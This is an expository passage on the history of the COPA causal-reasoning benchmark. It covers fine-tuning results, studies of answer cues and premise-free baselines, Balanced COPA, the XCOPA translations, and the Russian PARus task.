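Despite its small size, COPA became one of the eight tasks in *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). SuperGLUE was a harder replacement for GLUE, a set of nine language tests that many laboratories used to compare models. By July 2019, the best system scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the estimated 87.1 for people. Wang and colleagues invited proposals for the new benchmark, received about 30, and dropped tasks that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT.

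SuperGLUE uses 400 of COPA's development questions for training and 100 for tuning, and keeps the 500 test questions as they were. Participants received the test questions without answers and could submit at most six times a month. These restrictions did little to protect COPA, because anyone could already download the test half from Gordon's site. The overall score is a plain average of the eight task scores, so COPA's 500 test questions count for as much as the 10,000 in a reading test built from news articles.

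Online workers who answered a sample of the questions scored 100%. BERT-large scored 70.6%, slightly below the best word-counting system. The test, which had drawn one competing team in 2012, was now part of SuperGLUE. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how SuperGLUE became a general marker of progress in language processing.

### Fine-tuning on 500 questions

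A pretrained model reads a string of text, so researchers first have to turn each COPA question into strings. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, which had identified the cues in COPA's wording, describes one way to do this, in which each alternative is joined with the premise in its own string. The supposed cause always comes first, so the string starts with the premise if the question asks for an effect and with the alternative if it asks for a cause. For the toe question, the strings are "He dropped a hammer on his foot. The man broke his toe." and "He got a hole in his sock. The man broke his toe." BERT also receives a marker between the two sentences, as it did when it learned to judge whether one sentence follows another.

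The model converts each string into a list of numbers z, and a small added layer turns the list into a single score, y = w·z + b. The alternative with the higher score is the model's answer. In training, the two scores become a probability for the correct alternative:

P(correct) = e^(y_correct) / (e^(y_correct) + e^(y_wrong))

If the hammer scores 1.2 and the sock 0.2, the hammer's probability is 0.73. Training then slightly adjusts w, b and all 340 million of BERT-large's parameters to raise that probability, and repeats this with other questions.

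*Clever Hans* used 450 questions for training and 50 to decide when to stop. Training went through the 450 questions ten times in groups of 32, which made only about 140 updates to the model. Accuracy on the 50 questions is a rough guide, since each is worth two percentage points, so the paper repeated every run three times with different random starting points and averaged the results.

Li, Chen and Van Durme (2019), in *Learning to Rank for Plausible Plausibility*, objected to the usual training target. It keeps pushing the correct alternative towards a probability of 1 and the other towards 0, although COPA's wrong alternatives are often quite possible. They proposed a loss that only asks the correct alternative to lead by a set margin ξ:

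loss = max(0, ξ − y_correct + y_wrong)

With their margin of 0.37, the hammer's lead of 1.0 already gives zero loss, so that example no longer changes the model. The scores also end closer together. On a question about why a girl landed in a pool, the usual method gave 0.97 to her jumping off the diving board and 0.03 to her running on the pool deck, while the new one gave 0.52 and 0.48. Accuracy on COPA rose from 73.4% to 75.4%, or ten more correct answers. This two-point gain is smaller than the three-point standard deviation that Sap and colleagues found between their own BERT-large runs.

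### From 71% to about 90%

| System | Accuracy on COPA's 500 test questions |
|---|---|
| Best word-counting system (2017) | 71.2% or 71.4%, depending on the source |
| BERT-large, Wang and colleagues | 70.6% |
| BERT-base with the margin loss, Li and colleagues | 75.4% |
| BERT-large, Sap and colleagues | 75.0% on average, 80.8% in the best run |
| BERT-large trained on Social IQa first, Sap and colleagues | 80.1% on average, 83.4% in the best run |
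| BERT-large, *Clever Hans* | 76.5% on average |
| RoBERTa-large, *Clever Hans* | 87.7% on average |

*Clever Hans* also lists a result of 90.6% that others had reported for RoBERTa-large. BERT's average lead over word counting was about five points, roughly the gap between Sap and colleagues' average run and their best one. RoBERTa-large gained another eleven points. These scores are now only of historical interest, but RoBERTa-large's gain changed how people thought about the test.

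RoBERTa has the same basic design as BERT. *RoBERTa* (2019) reports that its developers trained it on 160 GB of text instead of 13 GB, with larger batches and for longer. The extra text accounted for little of the improvement in their comparison on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT-large scored 86.6%. A better training procedure on about the same amount of text raised the score to 89.0%, ten times as much text raised it to 89.3%, and five times as many training steps raised it to 90.2%. The developers did not run this comparison on COPA, so how much each change contributed there is unknown.

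A model could hardly have learned about the hammers, umbrellas and bottles in 500 questions from 450 others, so most of the knowledge it used must have come from pretraining. *Clever Hans* tested this more directly by leaving the pretrained parameters unchanged and training only the small scoring layer. BERT-large then scored 71.7% and RoBERTa-large 76.4%. With no COPA training, BERT-base's pretrained prediction of whether one sentence follows another scored 66.4%, about the same as counting words in ten million weblog stories.

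In 2012, COPA's organisers expressed doubts about whether ordinary text carries the information needed for commonsense reasoning. The 2019 results were strong evidence against those doubts, and researchers concluded that text carries much of this information. *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need* (2020), which covers COPA, SWAG, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, takes its title from this conclusion.

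Talmor and colleagues pointed out that people seldom write down what everybody knows, which should limit what a model can learn from text. Zellers and colleagues described BERT as a "rapid surface learner" that picks up the quirks of whichever dataset it trains on. As evidence, they reported that BERT-large scored 34.6% on HellaSwag after training on SWAG, although both tests ask what happens next. COPA's overall score could not show whether BERT was relying on such quirks there, but *Clever Hans* found that most of BERT's lead over word counting came from questions a model could answer without the premise.

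## 2019 to 2022: answering without the premise

Without its premise, a COPA question gives the reader nothing to explain, only two alternatives, such as a man dropping a hammer on his foot or getting a hole in his sock. A system that sees only the alternatives should therefore score about 50%, and a higher score means that the alternatives contain cues to the answer. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues ran this test on RoBERTa in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*. The title refers to a horse that seemed able to do simple mental tasks but was responding to its handler's unintentional cues.

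RoBERTa, trained on the alternatives alone, averaged 59.6% test accuracy over three runs. On a 500-question test, that is more than four standard deviations above the score expected from guessing.

### Measuring a giveaway word

To find out what gave the answers away, the team counted words with three measures from Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. The applicability of a word, α, is the number of questions in which it occurs in one alternative but not in the other. Its productivity, π, is the share of those questions in which the alternative containing the word is the correct one. Its coverage, ξ, is the share of all n questions to which it applies:

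ξ = α / n

In COPA's 500 development questions, "a" occurs in exactly one of the alternatives 106 times, so its coverage is 106/500, or 21.2%. The alternative with "a" is correct in 61 of the 106 questions and wrong in 45, which makes its productivity 57.5%. Suppose a program picks the alternative with "a" wherever it can and guesses on the rest. With two options, its expected accuracy is

0.5 + ξ(π − 0.5)

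which comes to 0.5 + 0.212 × 0.075, or 51.6%. A productivity below 50% is just as useful, because the program can avoid the word. The last column below applies the better rule to each of the five words with the highest coverage.

| Word | Applicability | Coverage | Productivity | Accuracy of the one-word rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 106 | 21.2% | 57.5% | 51.6% |
| the | 85 | 17.0% | 38.8% | 51.9% |
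| to | 82 | 16.4% | 40.2% | 51.6% |
| was | 55 | 11.0% | 61.8% | 51.3% |
| in | 47 | 9.4% | 55.3% | 50.5% |

None of these words alone adds even two points of accuracy, and a split at least as uneven as 61 to 45 would occur by chance about one time in seven. RoBERTa must have combined many weak hints, or used something other than single words. A classifier using only how common each word is in English scored 53.5%, which could be luck.

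Other tests have much stronger cues. Niven and Kao studied one in which the system reads a claim and a reason and picks the unstated assumption that connects them. In that test, "not" has a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%, so the same formula gives 57%. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2021) examined a test that presents a false statement, such as "He drinks apple", and asks which of three reasons explains why it makes no sense. RoBERTa-large scored 85.4% without seeing the statement, compared with a chance level of 33.3%. The correct reason often denies something, so "not" was a good predictor of it. Simple rules also solve part of a Russian benchmark, and some news headlines look like causes on their own.

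### Easy and hard test questions

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues then used the premise-free model to split COPA's test set into 190 easy questions, which the model answered correctly in all three runs, and 310 hard ones.

At 59.6%, the premise-free model got about 298 questions right per run. Subtracting the 190 easy ones leaves 108 of the 310 hard ones, or 35%, well below chance. Many hard questions therefore contain cues that point to the wrong alternative, and a model that has learned to rely on such cues should lose points on those questions.

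| System | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Counting words in weblog stories | 65.8% | 65.2% |
| Best word-counting system (2017) | 75.3% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 91.6% | 85.3% |

The weblog system never trained on COPA, and it did equally well on both groups, so the easy questions are not easier for every system. BERT's 12-point gap between the groups suggests that it learned the hints. The team wrote that BERT's improvement over earlier systems came almost entirely from the easy questions, which slightly overstates their share. Weighted by group size, the easy questions account for about 3.3 of the 5.1 points by which BERT beat the best word-counting system.

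RoBERTa's gap of 6.3 points is the same as that of the best word-counting system, which took its causal scores from a large corpus and so could not have learned COPA's quirks. RoBERTa also beat that system by 16 points on the hard questions, a lead that cues in the alternatives cannot explain.

### A second premise for every question

Removing the easy questions from the training set would have left too few to train on, so the team made the cues useless instead. They kept both alternatives of each development question and wrote a new premise that makes the wrong alternative correct. In one original question, a stain came out of a shirt, and the correct cause is that the speaker bleached the shirt rather than patched it. In the mirrored question, the shirt no longer has a hole, and the correct cause is that the speaker patched it. Similarly, the question about the man with the broken toe is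 paired with one about a man who hid his feet because he had a hole in his sock.

Balanced COPA has 500 original and 500 mirrored questions, so every alternative is correct once and wrong once. The word "a" applies to 212 questions and marks the correct alternative in 106 of them (61 original and 45 mirrored), so its productivity is exactly 50%. The same is true of every other word.

Five fluent English speakers who knew language processing wrote the new premises. They were told to reuse as much of the old premise's wording as they could, keep its length and style, and avoid words that also occur in the alternatives, as well as any direct association between the new premise and its correct alternative.

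The team checked 100 questions from each version with online workers, three to a question, and scored the majority answer:

| Questions | Human accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Original COPA | 100.0% | 0.973 |
| Balanced COPA | 97.0% | 0.798 |

They considered the two versions comparable in difficulty, but the kappas suggest a larger difference than the accuracies do. Assuming workers chose the two answers about equally often, the kappas imply that two workers would disagree on about 1% of the original questions and 10% of the balanced ones. Some workers may have disagreed because a new premise could differ very little from the old one. In one original question, the speaker receives a package in the mail and becomes curious. In the mirrored one, the speaker receives "someone's package" and takes it to the post office. A hurried worker could easily miss the change.

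### Scores after the cues were gone

The team retrained both models on Balanced COPA and tested them on the same 500 test questions. They also trained them on half of Balanced COPA to rule out the larger training set as the cause of any change.

| Training questions | BERT easy | BERT hard | RoBERTa easy | RoBERTa hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 original | 83.9% | 71.9% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| 1,000 balanced | 74.7% | 74.4% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
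| 500 balanced | 76.8% | 72.8% | 87.4% | 85.4% |

When trained on all 1,000 questions, both models did equally well on easy and hard questions. BERT lost nine points on the easy questions, a fair estimate of how much the cues had raised its score there. It gained a little on the hard ones, and its overall score fell only from 76.5% to 74.5%, less than the 2.7-point standard deviation between its runs. RoBERTa's overall score rose from 87.7% to 89.0%. Its score on the hard questions barely changed when it was trained on only 500 balanced questions, so its gain on them with all 1,000 probably came from having more examples.

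The cues had inflated BERT's score, but BERT could still do most of the task without them. Niven and Kao had found much less evidence of comprehension on the argument test. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people, but it still scored 71% when it saw only the candidate assumptions. When they added a copy of each question with the claim negated, which reverses the right answer, BERT's best run fell to 53%. They concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

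Niven and Kao balanced the test questions, while Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues balanced only the training questions. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues also offered two explanations for the different results. The first is that BERT handles negation badly, and Niven and Kao used negation to build their mirrored questions. The second is that COPA may be an easier test, since counting which words occur together is enough to answer about 70% of its questions. If so, BERT may have learned mostly word associations even without the cues.

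A model that scores well without the premise may still use the premise when it is given. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) used a test of whether a premise entails a second sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. RoBERTa scored 70% from the second sentence alone. They took questions that looked answerable in this way and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. In one, a girl walking an ox in a green field became a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, so the sentence that she is riding her ox in a desert went from false to true. A model that relied only on the second sentence would keep its old answer. Given both sentences, RoBERTa chose the new label more than 70% of the time for almost every kind of change, but only 42% of the time when "neither" became entailment.

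### Training a model to distrust cues

Writing 500 new premises by hand is slow, so in 2021 Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues tried to get the same benefit from 100 balanced questions with meta-learning, which trains a model to learn in ways that carry over to different questions. In an inner loop, the model trains on a few small batches of ordinary COPA questions. In an outer loop, it answers a batch of balanced questions, and its errors are used to adjust the parameters the inner loop started from. A habit like preferring the alternative with "a" helps in the inner loop but fails in the outer one, so the adjustments discourage it.

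RoBERTa-large trained this way scored 92.6% on the easy questions and 89.7% on the hard ones. The same model scored 90.5% and 83.9% after ordinary training, and 90.0% and 88.1% after training on all of Balanced COPA. The smaller RoBERTa-base scored 87.9% and 78.4% after meta-learning, against 78.4% and 78.1% after training on Balanced COPA. Nearly all of its gain over balanced training was on the easy questions, which reopened the gap between easy and hard questions that balancing had closed. The smaller model may have reasoned better on the easy questions, or it may have kept using the cues.

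### Cues that need the premise

A premise-free test can only find cues in the alternatives. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed this with datasets built to contain trivial patterns that are visible only in the full question. A model that sees the whole input can get every question right by using the pattern, but a model that sees only part of it fails, which makes the dataset look sound.

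In *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, Han and Wang found that a program that picks the COPA alternative closest in meaning to the premise scores 66.8%, not far below their fine-tuned BERT at 69.5%. To test whether BERT was doing much the same, they added the premise itself as a third alternative, which people would ignore because an event can't cause itself. BERT's accuracy fell to 11.6%, compared with 59.3% when the third alternative was a random wrong answer from another question. RoBERTa fell from 83.3% to 66.7%.

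Han and Wang then tested whether the models distinguish questions about causes from questions about effects. For each test premise, they wrote a question of the opposite type. One premise is that the accident was the speaker's fault. The original question asks for the effect, and the answer is that the speaker felt guilty. They added a question asking for the cause, with the answer that the speaker was absent-minded, and gave both questions the same two alternatives. A system that ignores the question type picks the same alternative both times and scores exactly 50% on the resulting 1,000 questions.

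| Model | COPA test | Cause against effect | Same, after training on Balanced COPA | Same, with the added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 69.5% | 51.5% | 51.1% | 64.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.3% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 83.9% |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.6% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 86.3% |

BERT was barely better than a system that ignores the question. Training on Balanced COPA made all three models slightly worse. Han and Wang suspected that seeing each pair of alternatives twice had made the models rely more on similarity. They got much better results by adding a small penalty during training. When a training question has cause and effect swapped, neither alternative is a proper answer, so the penalty pushes the model's scores for the two alternatives closer together. The penalty also raised accuracy on the ordinary COPA test by one or two points.

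Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, examined prompting, which was then replacing the method of adding a new scoring layer. A prompt turns the question into a text with a gap, which the model fills using its existing ability to predict words, so it needs only a few examples. With 32 examples or fewer, RoBERTa-large did almost as well on the hard questions as on the easy ones (77.4% against 79.1% with eight examples). With 100 examples the gap grew, to 80.0% against 84.6%. Cues in the alternatives are specific to one dataset, and a model apparently has to be trained on a fair number of its questions to learn them.

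The same team then shuffled the words in every alternative, so that "She was certain she had the flu" became "She had was she the certain flu". RoBERTa still averaged 78%. They took this as evidence that the premise and the correct alternative share superficial cues. They then separated out the questions that most of their models could not answer in shuffled form. On those questions, prompted RoBERTa scored between 53.5% and 57.9%, compared with 82% to 88% on the others.

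That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. Judging from the overall scores, the difficult group has only about 90 questions, so a guesser's score could vary by about five points either way. The group also consists of questions that similar models had already failed, so it would contain many of the harder ones even if no cues existed. And it is debatable whether success with shuffled words is superficial. A person who reads "foot", "dropped" and "hammer" in any order can use knowledge of hammers to work out what happened to the toe.

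A different response was to ask for reasons as well as answers. In *COPA-SSE*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to write 9,747 short explanations for the 1,500 questions in Balanced COPA and the test set combined, and had other workers rate them from one to five. They then trained models to predict the ratings. The largest model's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the human ratings when it was given the question, the answer and the explanation, and 0.52 when it was given the explanation alone. It could therefore predict the ratings nearly as well without the question and answer that the explanation was about.

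### Premise-free tests on current models

No one seems to have published a study that tested COPA without its premises on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest is the 2026 version of *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, in which Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 3 12B several commonsense tests with and without the question text. PIQA's questions are about practical physical tasks, and Global PIQA is a later multilingual version with manual corrections.

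| Test | Options | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2 | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| Global PIQA, English | 2 | 84.6% | 79.7% |
| Winogrande | 2 | 58.9% | 49.8% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 79.2% | 64.6% |

On PIQA, Gemma did far better without the question than RoBERTa had done on COPA's alternatives in 2019, even though Gemma had no training on the answers. Its accuracy fell to chance only on Winogrande, whose options are single words. The team also ran a wider set of models on HellaSwag and found that about 68% of their predictions stayed the same when the question text was removed. Many of these unchanged predictions were wrong, which is one reason the team doubted that memorised answers were the main explanation. Another explanation is the poor quality of the wrong endings. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged implausible wrong endings in 85% of the questions, and one ending recommends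 car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

Written reasoning can show how models answer when the question is withheld. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from three tests of school, college and graduate knowledge. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on the school science test. The team read 180 reasoning texts by three other models on that test and found some crude tricks, such as choosing the only number with a 5 in it. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out options that were false regardless of the question, or tried to guess the missing question. Their guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when they went on to answer correctly, and 9% when they answered wrongly. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, though these texts passed the team's checks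 for that. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, found that the strongest current models could reconstruct about 25% of the hidden questions from the four options.

In 2019, RoBERTa's score of 59.6% without the premise pointed to a flaw in COPA's wording. A similar score from a current model could equally come from inferring that a man who drops a hammer on his foot is more likely to need explaining than one with a hole in his sock. Mirrored questions prevent both the flawed wording and this kind of inference from raising the score, because a system that sees only the alternatives and always picks the same one gets exactly one question of each pair right. Balanced COPA mirrored only the half of COPA that models then used for training. Current models can answer COPA questions without that training, so the 1,000 balanced questions could now serve as a test, although the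 mirrored ones have been public since 2019.

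## 2020 onward: COPA in Russian and other languages

From 2020, researchers produced versions of COPA in other languages. According to *XCOPA* (2020), which translated part of COPA into eleven languages, tests of commonsense reasoning had until then existed almost only in English. The one exception was the Winograd Schema Challenge, Levesque's pronoun test, which had Japanese, French and Portuguese versions. There was no comparable test for models built for Tamil or Russian.

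Translation also helps show why a model fails in a particular language. If a model regularly answers questions correctly in English but gets the same questions wrong in Tamil, it has the knowledge they require, so it must have trouble with Tamil or with applying in Tamil what it learned in English. Separate tests written in the two languages could not support that conclusion, because one might be harder.

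### What a translation can break

American English speakers wrote COPA, and many of its scenes are American. The XCOPA translators had to translate references to bowling balls, hamburgers, lotteries, parallel parking, parking meters, mortgages, lobbyists and judges' gavels, as well as phrases such as putting a caller on hold. Their instructions were to paraphrase if possible, otherwise to substitute something similar, and to spell the English word in the local script only as a last resort. The Tamil and Haitian Creole versions use the word for "pipe" in place of "faucet", and the Tamil version uses "pauliṅ pantu" for "bowling ball".

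Such a borrowing is faithful to the English but changes what the question tests. Most Americans know that a bowling ball is heavy, so for them the question tests commonsense knowledge. For a reader who has never seen one, it tests wider world knowledge, and a wrong answer wouldn't be evidence of how well that reader understands causes.

Translating COPA into Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian or Mandarin can remove clues to the order of events, because these languages have no grammatical tense. That order matters when a reader decides which event caused the other. One Mandarin sentence in XCOPA can mean either "I want to conserve energy" or "I wanted to conserve energy". Mandarin has an optional marker for completed actions, but the XCOPA team preferred to omit it where the sentence sounded natural without it, so readers must infer the timing from context.

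Russian grammar can also give an answer away, for example through gender. Past-tense verbs are masculine or feminine according to the subject, so in COPA's question about a speaker who receives a package, a translator has to decide whether the speaker is a man or a woman. If the verbs made the speaker a woman in the premise and a man in one alternative, a reader could reject that alternative from the grammar alone. Names such as Alex and Remy in Social IQa raise the same problem because they could belong to men or women in English, but a translator would have to choose a gender for a Russian past-tense verb. COPA mostly avoids names.

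Pronouns are even riskier to translate. In a well-known Winograd question, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large. The Russian version works because the words for trophy and suitcase are both masculine, so "it" could refer to either. If the translator had used the word for bag instead of suitcase, which is feminine, the pronoun's gender would have revealed the answer.

### One translator for each language

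XCOPA covers Estonian, Haitian Creole, Indonesian, Italian, a variety of Quechua, Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese, each from a different language family. The languages with the most text online tend to belong to a few families and regions, and a model can carry over much of what it learned from one such language to another. Its average score on those languages would therefore overstate how well it does in others.

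One of their measures of variety is the entropy of the sample's distribution over six large regions of the world. Seven of the languages are from Eurasia, and Africa, North America, South America and the islands of South-East Asia and the Pacific have one each, which gives

−(7/11) log₂(7/11) − 4 × (1/11) log₂(1/11) = 1.67

Three of the five multilingual datasets that the team used for comparison score zero, because all their languages come from one region.

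A crowdsourcing trial was quick and cheap but produced poor translations, so the team hired one carefully selected translator per language. Each translated COPA's 100 validation questions and 500 test questions in 12 to 20 hours, at an average of £15 an hour. Translating a premise and its two alternatives and labelling the question therefore took one to two minutes on average.

Before translating a question, each translator read it in English and chose the more plausible alternative. They then made sure that the same alternative stayed correct in translation. The team used the eleven translators' majority choice as the label, and it matched COPA's own answer on all 100 validation questions.

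The eleven translators all agreed on 84 of the 100 validation questions. One translator dissented on ten questions, two on five, and three on one. Of the 55 pairs of translators, 10 disagree on a question with one dissenter, 18 on a question with two, and 24 on a question with three. In total, 214 of 5,500 pairs disagree, or 3.9%. If both answers were equally common, Fleiss' kappa is (0.961 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.92. Han and Wang's relabelling of the test questions in 2021 gave almost the same figure.

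The team traced only two of the 16 disputed questions to the translator's background. In one of them, a judge pounds a gavel either because the courtroom is in uproar or because the jury has announced its verdict, and choosing the right answer depends on knowing how American trials work. The other 14 were ambiguous for anyone. For example, a detective who reveals an anomaly in a case might scrap his theory or finalise it.

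XCOPA keeps all the questions on which the translator's label differed from the majority's. The team left the translations unchanged, replaced the translator's label with the majority's, and marked these questions so that users can find them. On the test set, translators' agreement with the majority ranged from 94.8% of questions in Quechua to 100% in Indonesian. A model that gave the same answers as the Quechua translator would therefore get 26 of the 500 Quechua questions wrong.

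These agreement figures come from eleven people reading English. They show that COPA's answers hold for readers from many countries who know English well, and perhaps know something of American life through it, but not that readers of the translations would choose the same answers. The team tested this directly only in Italian, where four native speakers labelled the translated questions, and took the result to support letting the majority overrule a single translator.

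### Scores in eleven languages

The models of 2020 did much worse on XCOPA than on COPA. The best multilingual model, XLM-R Large, was a relative of RoBERTa trained on text in about 100 languages. After fine-tuning on COPA's 400 English training questions, it averaged 52.4% over the eleven languages, barely above chance. First training it on Social IQa and tuning it with translated validation questions raised the average to 69.1%.

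The team also ran XLM-R Large without the premise, and without the line that says whether the question asks for a cause or an effect. Separately, they translated the questions back into English with Google Translate and tested the English-only RoBERTa-large on them. The table gives the results for seven of the languages, including English.

| Language | XLM-R, no premise | XLM-R, no cause/effect line | XLM-R, full question | RoBERTa, after translation into English |
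|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.0% | 76.2% | 84.2% | 88.4% (no translation needed) |
| Indonesian | 62.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 82.2% |
| Mandarin | 63.2% | 70.8% | 78.6% | 86.0% |
| Thai | 60.6% | 70.2% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Italian | 56.6% | 72.8% | 72.6% | 77.8% |
| Estonian | 56.2% | 63.8% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| Swahili | 56.0% | 59.0% | 59.2% | 74.2% |

The Swahili result is the clearest example of a score that measures little of a model's world knowledge. XLM-R Large scored 59.2% on the Swahili questions, and the same model scored 74.0% when those questions were machine-translated into English. Its difficulty was with Swahili rather than with the everyday situations in the questions. The same is true of Haitian Creole, which was absent from XLM-R's training text. The model did no better than guessing on the original questions and scored 70.0% after translation.

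The team tried to teach the smaller XLM-R Haitian Creole and Quechua, the two languages missing from its original pretraining data, by continuing its pretraining on Wikipedia and religious texts or on a 5,000-word dictionary. None of this material was specifically about causes. In the setting that used only Social IQa for fine-tuning, the best of these methods raised accuracy from 49.2% to 58.6% in Haitian Creole and from 51.0% to 57.9% in Quechua.

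The scores without the premise were clearly above chance, though the team concluded that they were not much better than chance. On 500 questions, 63.2% is almost six standard deviations above 50%, and even the 56.0% for Swahili is nearly three. The cues in COPA's alternatives therefore survived translation, at least partly. In Mandarin, those cues can't be words like "a" and "the", because the language has no articles. The model had presumably learned from the English questions which kinds of event tend to be right answers, and the events are the same in every language.

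Hiding the cause/effect line lowered XLM-R's score by eight points in English but did not lower it in Italian or Swahili. In those two languages, the model apparently chose the alternative that went best with the premise, whether the question asked for a cause or an effect. Han and Wang found the same pattern in English models when they asked for both the cause and the effect of a single premise.

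### PARus, the Russian COPA

XCOPA has no Russian version, but Russian already had a counterpart to COPA called PARus. It is one of nine tasks modelled on the English SuperGLUE that Shavrina, Fenogenova and colleagues (2020) presented in *RussianSuperGLUE*. They argued that existing benchmarks made the development of machine intelligence "anglo-centric", and that the multilingual collections that included Russian consisted of much simpler tasks.

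According to the 2020 paper, PARus is a translation of COPA that professional editors then revised. *PARus*, a page by Shavrina, Fenogenova and colleagues that documents the task for the later benchmark MERA, also describes it as a translation of COPA, but further down it traces the examples in Russian SuperGLUE to open news sources and literary magazines. That sentence probably refers to tasks like TERRa and RCB, which the 2020 paper describes as drawn from a large web corpus. For TERRa, the team used only the corpus's news and fiction. PARus sentences also average about five words, which would be unusually short for a newspaper. An unrelated dataset of parsed Russian sentences is also called PARus.

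The 2020 paper reports that PARus keeps COPA's SuperGLUE split of 400 training, 100 validation and 500 test questions, but its table gives 500, 100 and 400, presumably because the training and test numbers were swapped. *Russian SuperGLUE 1.1* (Fenogenova, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2022) gives 400, 100 and 500. It also lists some scores, such as 67.6%, that would be impossible on a test set of 400 questions.

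The paper's sample question is a translated COPA item. The premise is that the guests at a party were hiding behind the sofa, and the reader has to choose whether this was because it was a surprise party or because it was a birthday. The answer is the surprise party, since a birthday explains the party but not the hiding. To find it, the reader has to know the custom in which guests hide and then jump out at the person they are celebrating.

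In English, the natural wording is "It was a surprise party" and "It was a birthday party", which differ in one word. In Russian, the correct alternative is "vecherinka-syurpriz", a compound that copies the English phrase and contains "vecherinka", the word for "party" in the premise. The wrong one is "den' rozhdeniya", which means only "birthday". A reader who knew nothing of surprise parties could pick the right alternative because it repeats a word from the premise. This example doesn't show that the other 999 questions have the same problem, but it shows how an accurate translation can introduce a superficial cue.

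To measure human performance, Shavrina and colleagues put the whole test set on Toloka, a Russian crowdsourcing site. Workers first passed a short training phase, and the team rejected those who did badly on control items. Three to five people answered each question, and the majority answer was right on 491 of the 500 questions (98.2%). If three people voted independently on each question, each would need to be right only about 92% of the time to produce the same score.

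The first baselines were far lower:

| System | PARus accuracy, 2020 |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF with a simple classifier | 48.0% |
| Multilingual BERT | 58.8% |
| RuBERT | 61.0% |
| People, by majority vote | 98.2% |

TF-IDF represents a text by how often it uses each word, with less weight for words that are common across texts. RuBERT is multilingual BERT trained further on Russian news and Wikipedia. RuBERT's 61.0% is below the 65.4% that a method based on word counts in English weblogs scored on the same 500 questions almost ten years earlier. In English, BERT-large scored 70.6%. Like XLM-R's result in Swahili, the low Russian score probably reflects the model and its training text more than the difficulty of the questions, which people found about as easy in Russian as in English.

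These baseline scores also changed on the version 1.1 leaderboard, to 57.4% for RuBERT and 52.8% for multilingual BERT, although the PARus questions were the same. Differences of a few points between the early Russian models therefore mean very little.

### Solving Russian SuperGLUE with simple rules

In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks*, Iazykova, Bystrova and colleagues (2021), who were native speakers of Russian, tested how much of Russian SuperGLUE they could solve without a language model. For each task, they read the training data, wrote down simple regularities, and kept the ones that also worked on the validation data. They combined these rules into a program that made a trivial guess when no rule applied.

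The program did well on several tasks. In the validation set for DaNetQA, a test of yes-or-no questions, the answer was "no" every time the question began with the Russian for "does it belong to". On RWSD, the Russian Winograd questions, always answering "false" scored 66.9%, which matched the best score on the leaderboard. Several neural models, including multilingual T5, had the same score, so they had probably learned to always answer "false" too. Overall, the program scored 46.8 out of 100, level with the mid-sized Russian GPT-3 model and about five points behind RuBERT.

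PARus resisted. Its labels only record which alternative comes first, so there is no commonest answer to exploit. The team came up with two rules, both applied to lemmas, the dictionary forms of words:

| Rule | Share of validation questions it covers | Correct where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the alternative that shares more words with the premise | 22% | 64% |
| Choose the longer alternative | 59% | 52% |
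| Both together | 66% | 52% |

The first rule applies to 22 of the 100 questions and gets 14 right (64%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in seven. Even if the rule's true accuracy were 64%, using it on the questions it covers and guessing on the rest would give an expected accuracy of only 0.5 + 0.22 × (0.64 − 0.5), or 53.1%.

On the test set, the rules scored 47.0%, 47.8% or 50.8%, depending on the fallback. The paper's text gives the best result as 51.6%, but guessing could produce that score too. The best model on the leaderboard scored 90.8%. Iazykova and colleagues concluded that PARus fulfils its purpose and that solving it takes some commonsense causal reasoning.

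The failure of two handwritten rules on PARus doesn't show that it is free of cues to the right answer. A trained model can pick up many faint cues at once, as RoBERTa did with COPA's alternatives. XLM-R picked up such cues in every translation the XCOPA team tested it on. The study of the handwritten rules doesn't include a comparable test of PARus. Most of the neural models on the leaderboard didn't score far above the rules. Multilingual T5 scored 50.4%, RuBERT 57.4% and the largest Russian GPT-3 model 67.6%.

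The 90.8% score came from an ensemble called Golden Transformer. Fenogenova and colleagues attribute the 15-point jump in the best overall Russian score to combining several models, automatic translation and a classifier that set the models' weights. If the ensemble translated PARus back into English, its task was very close to COPA, on which English models were already scoring around 90%. Its lead on PARus would then reflect the ability of English models more than that of Russian ones.

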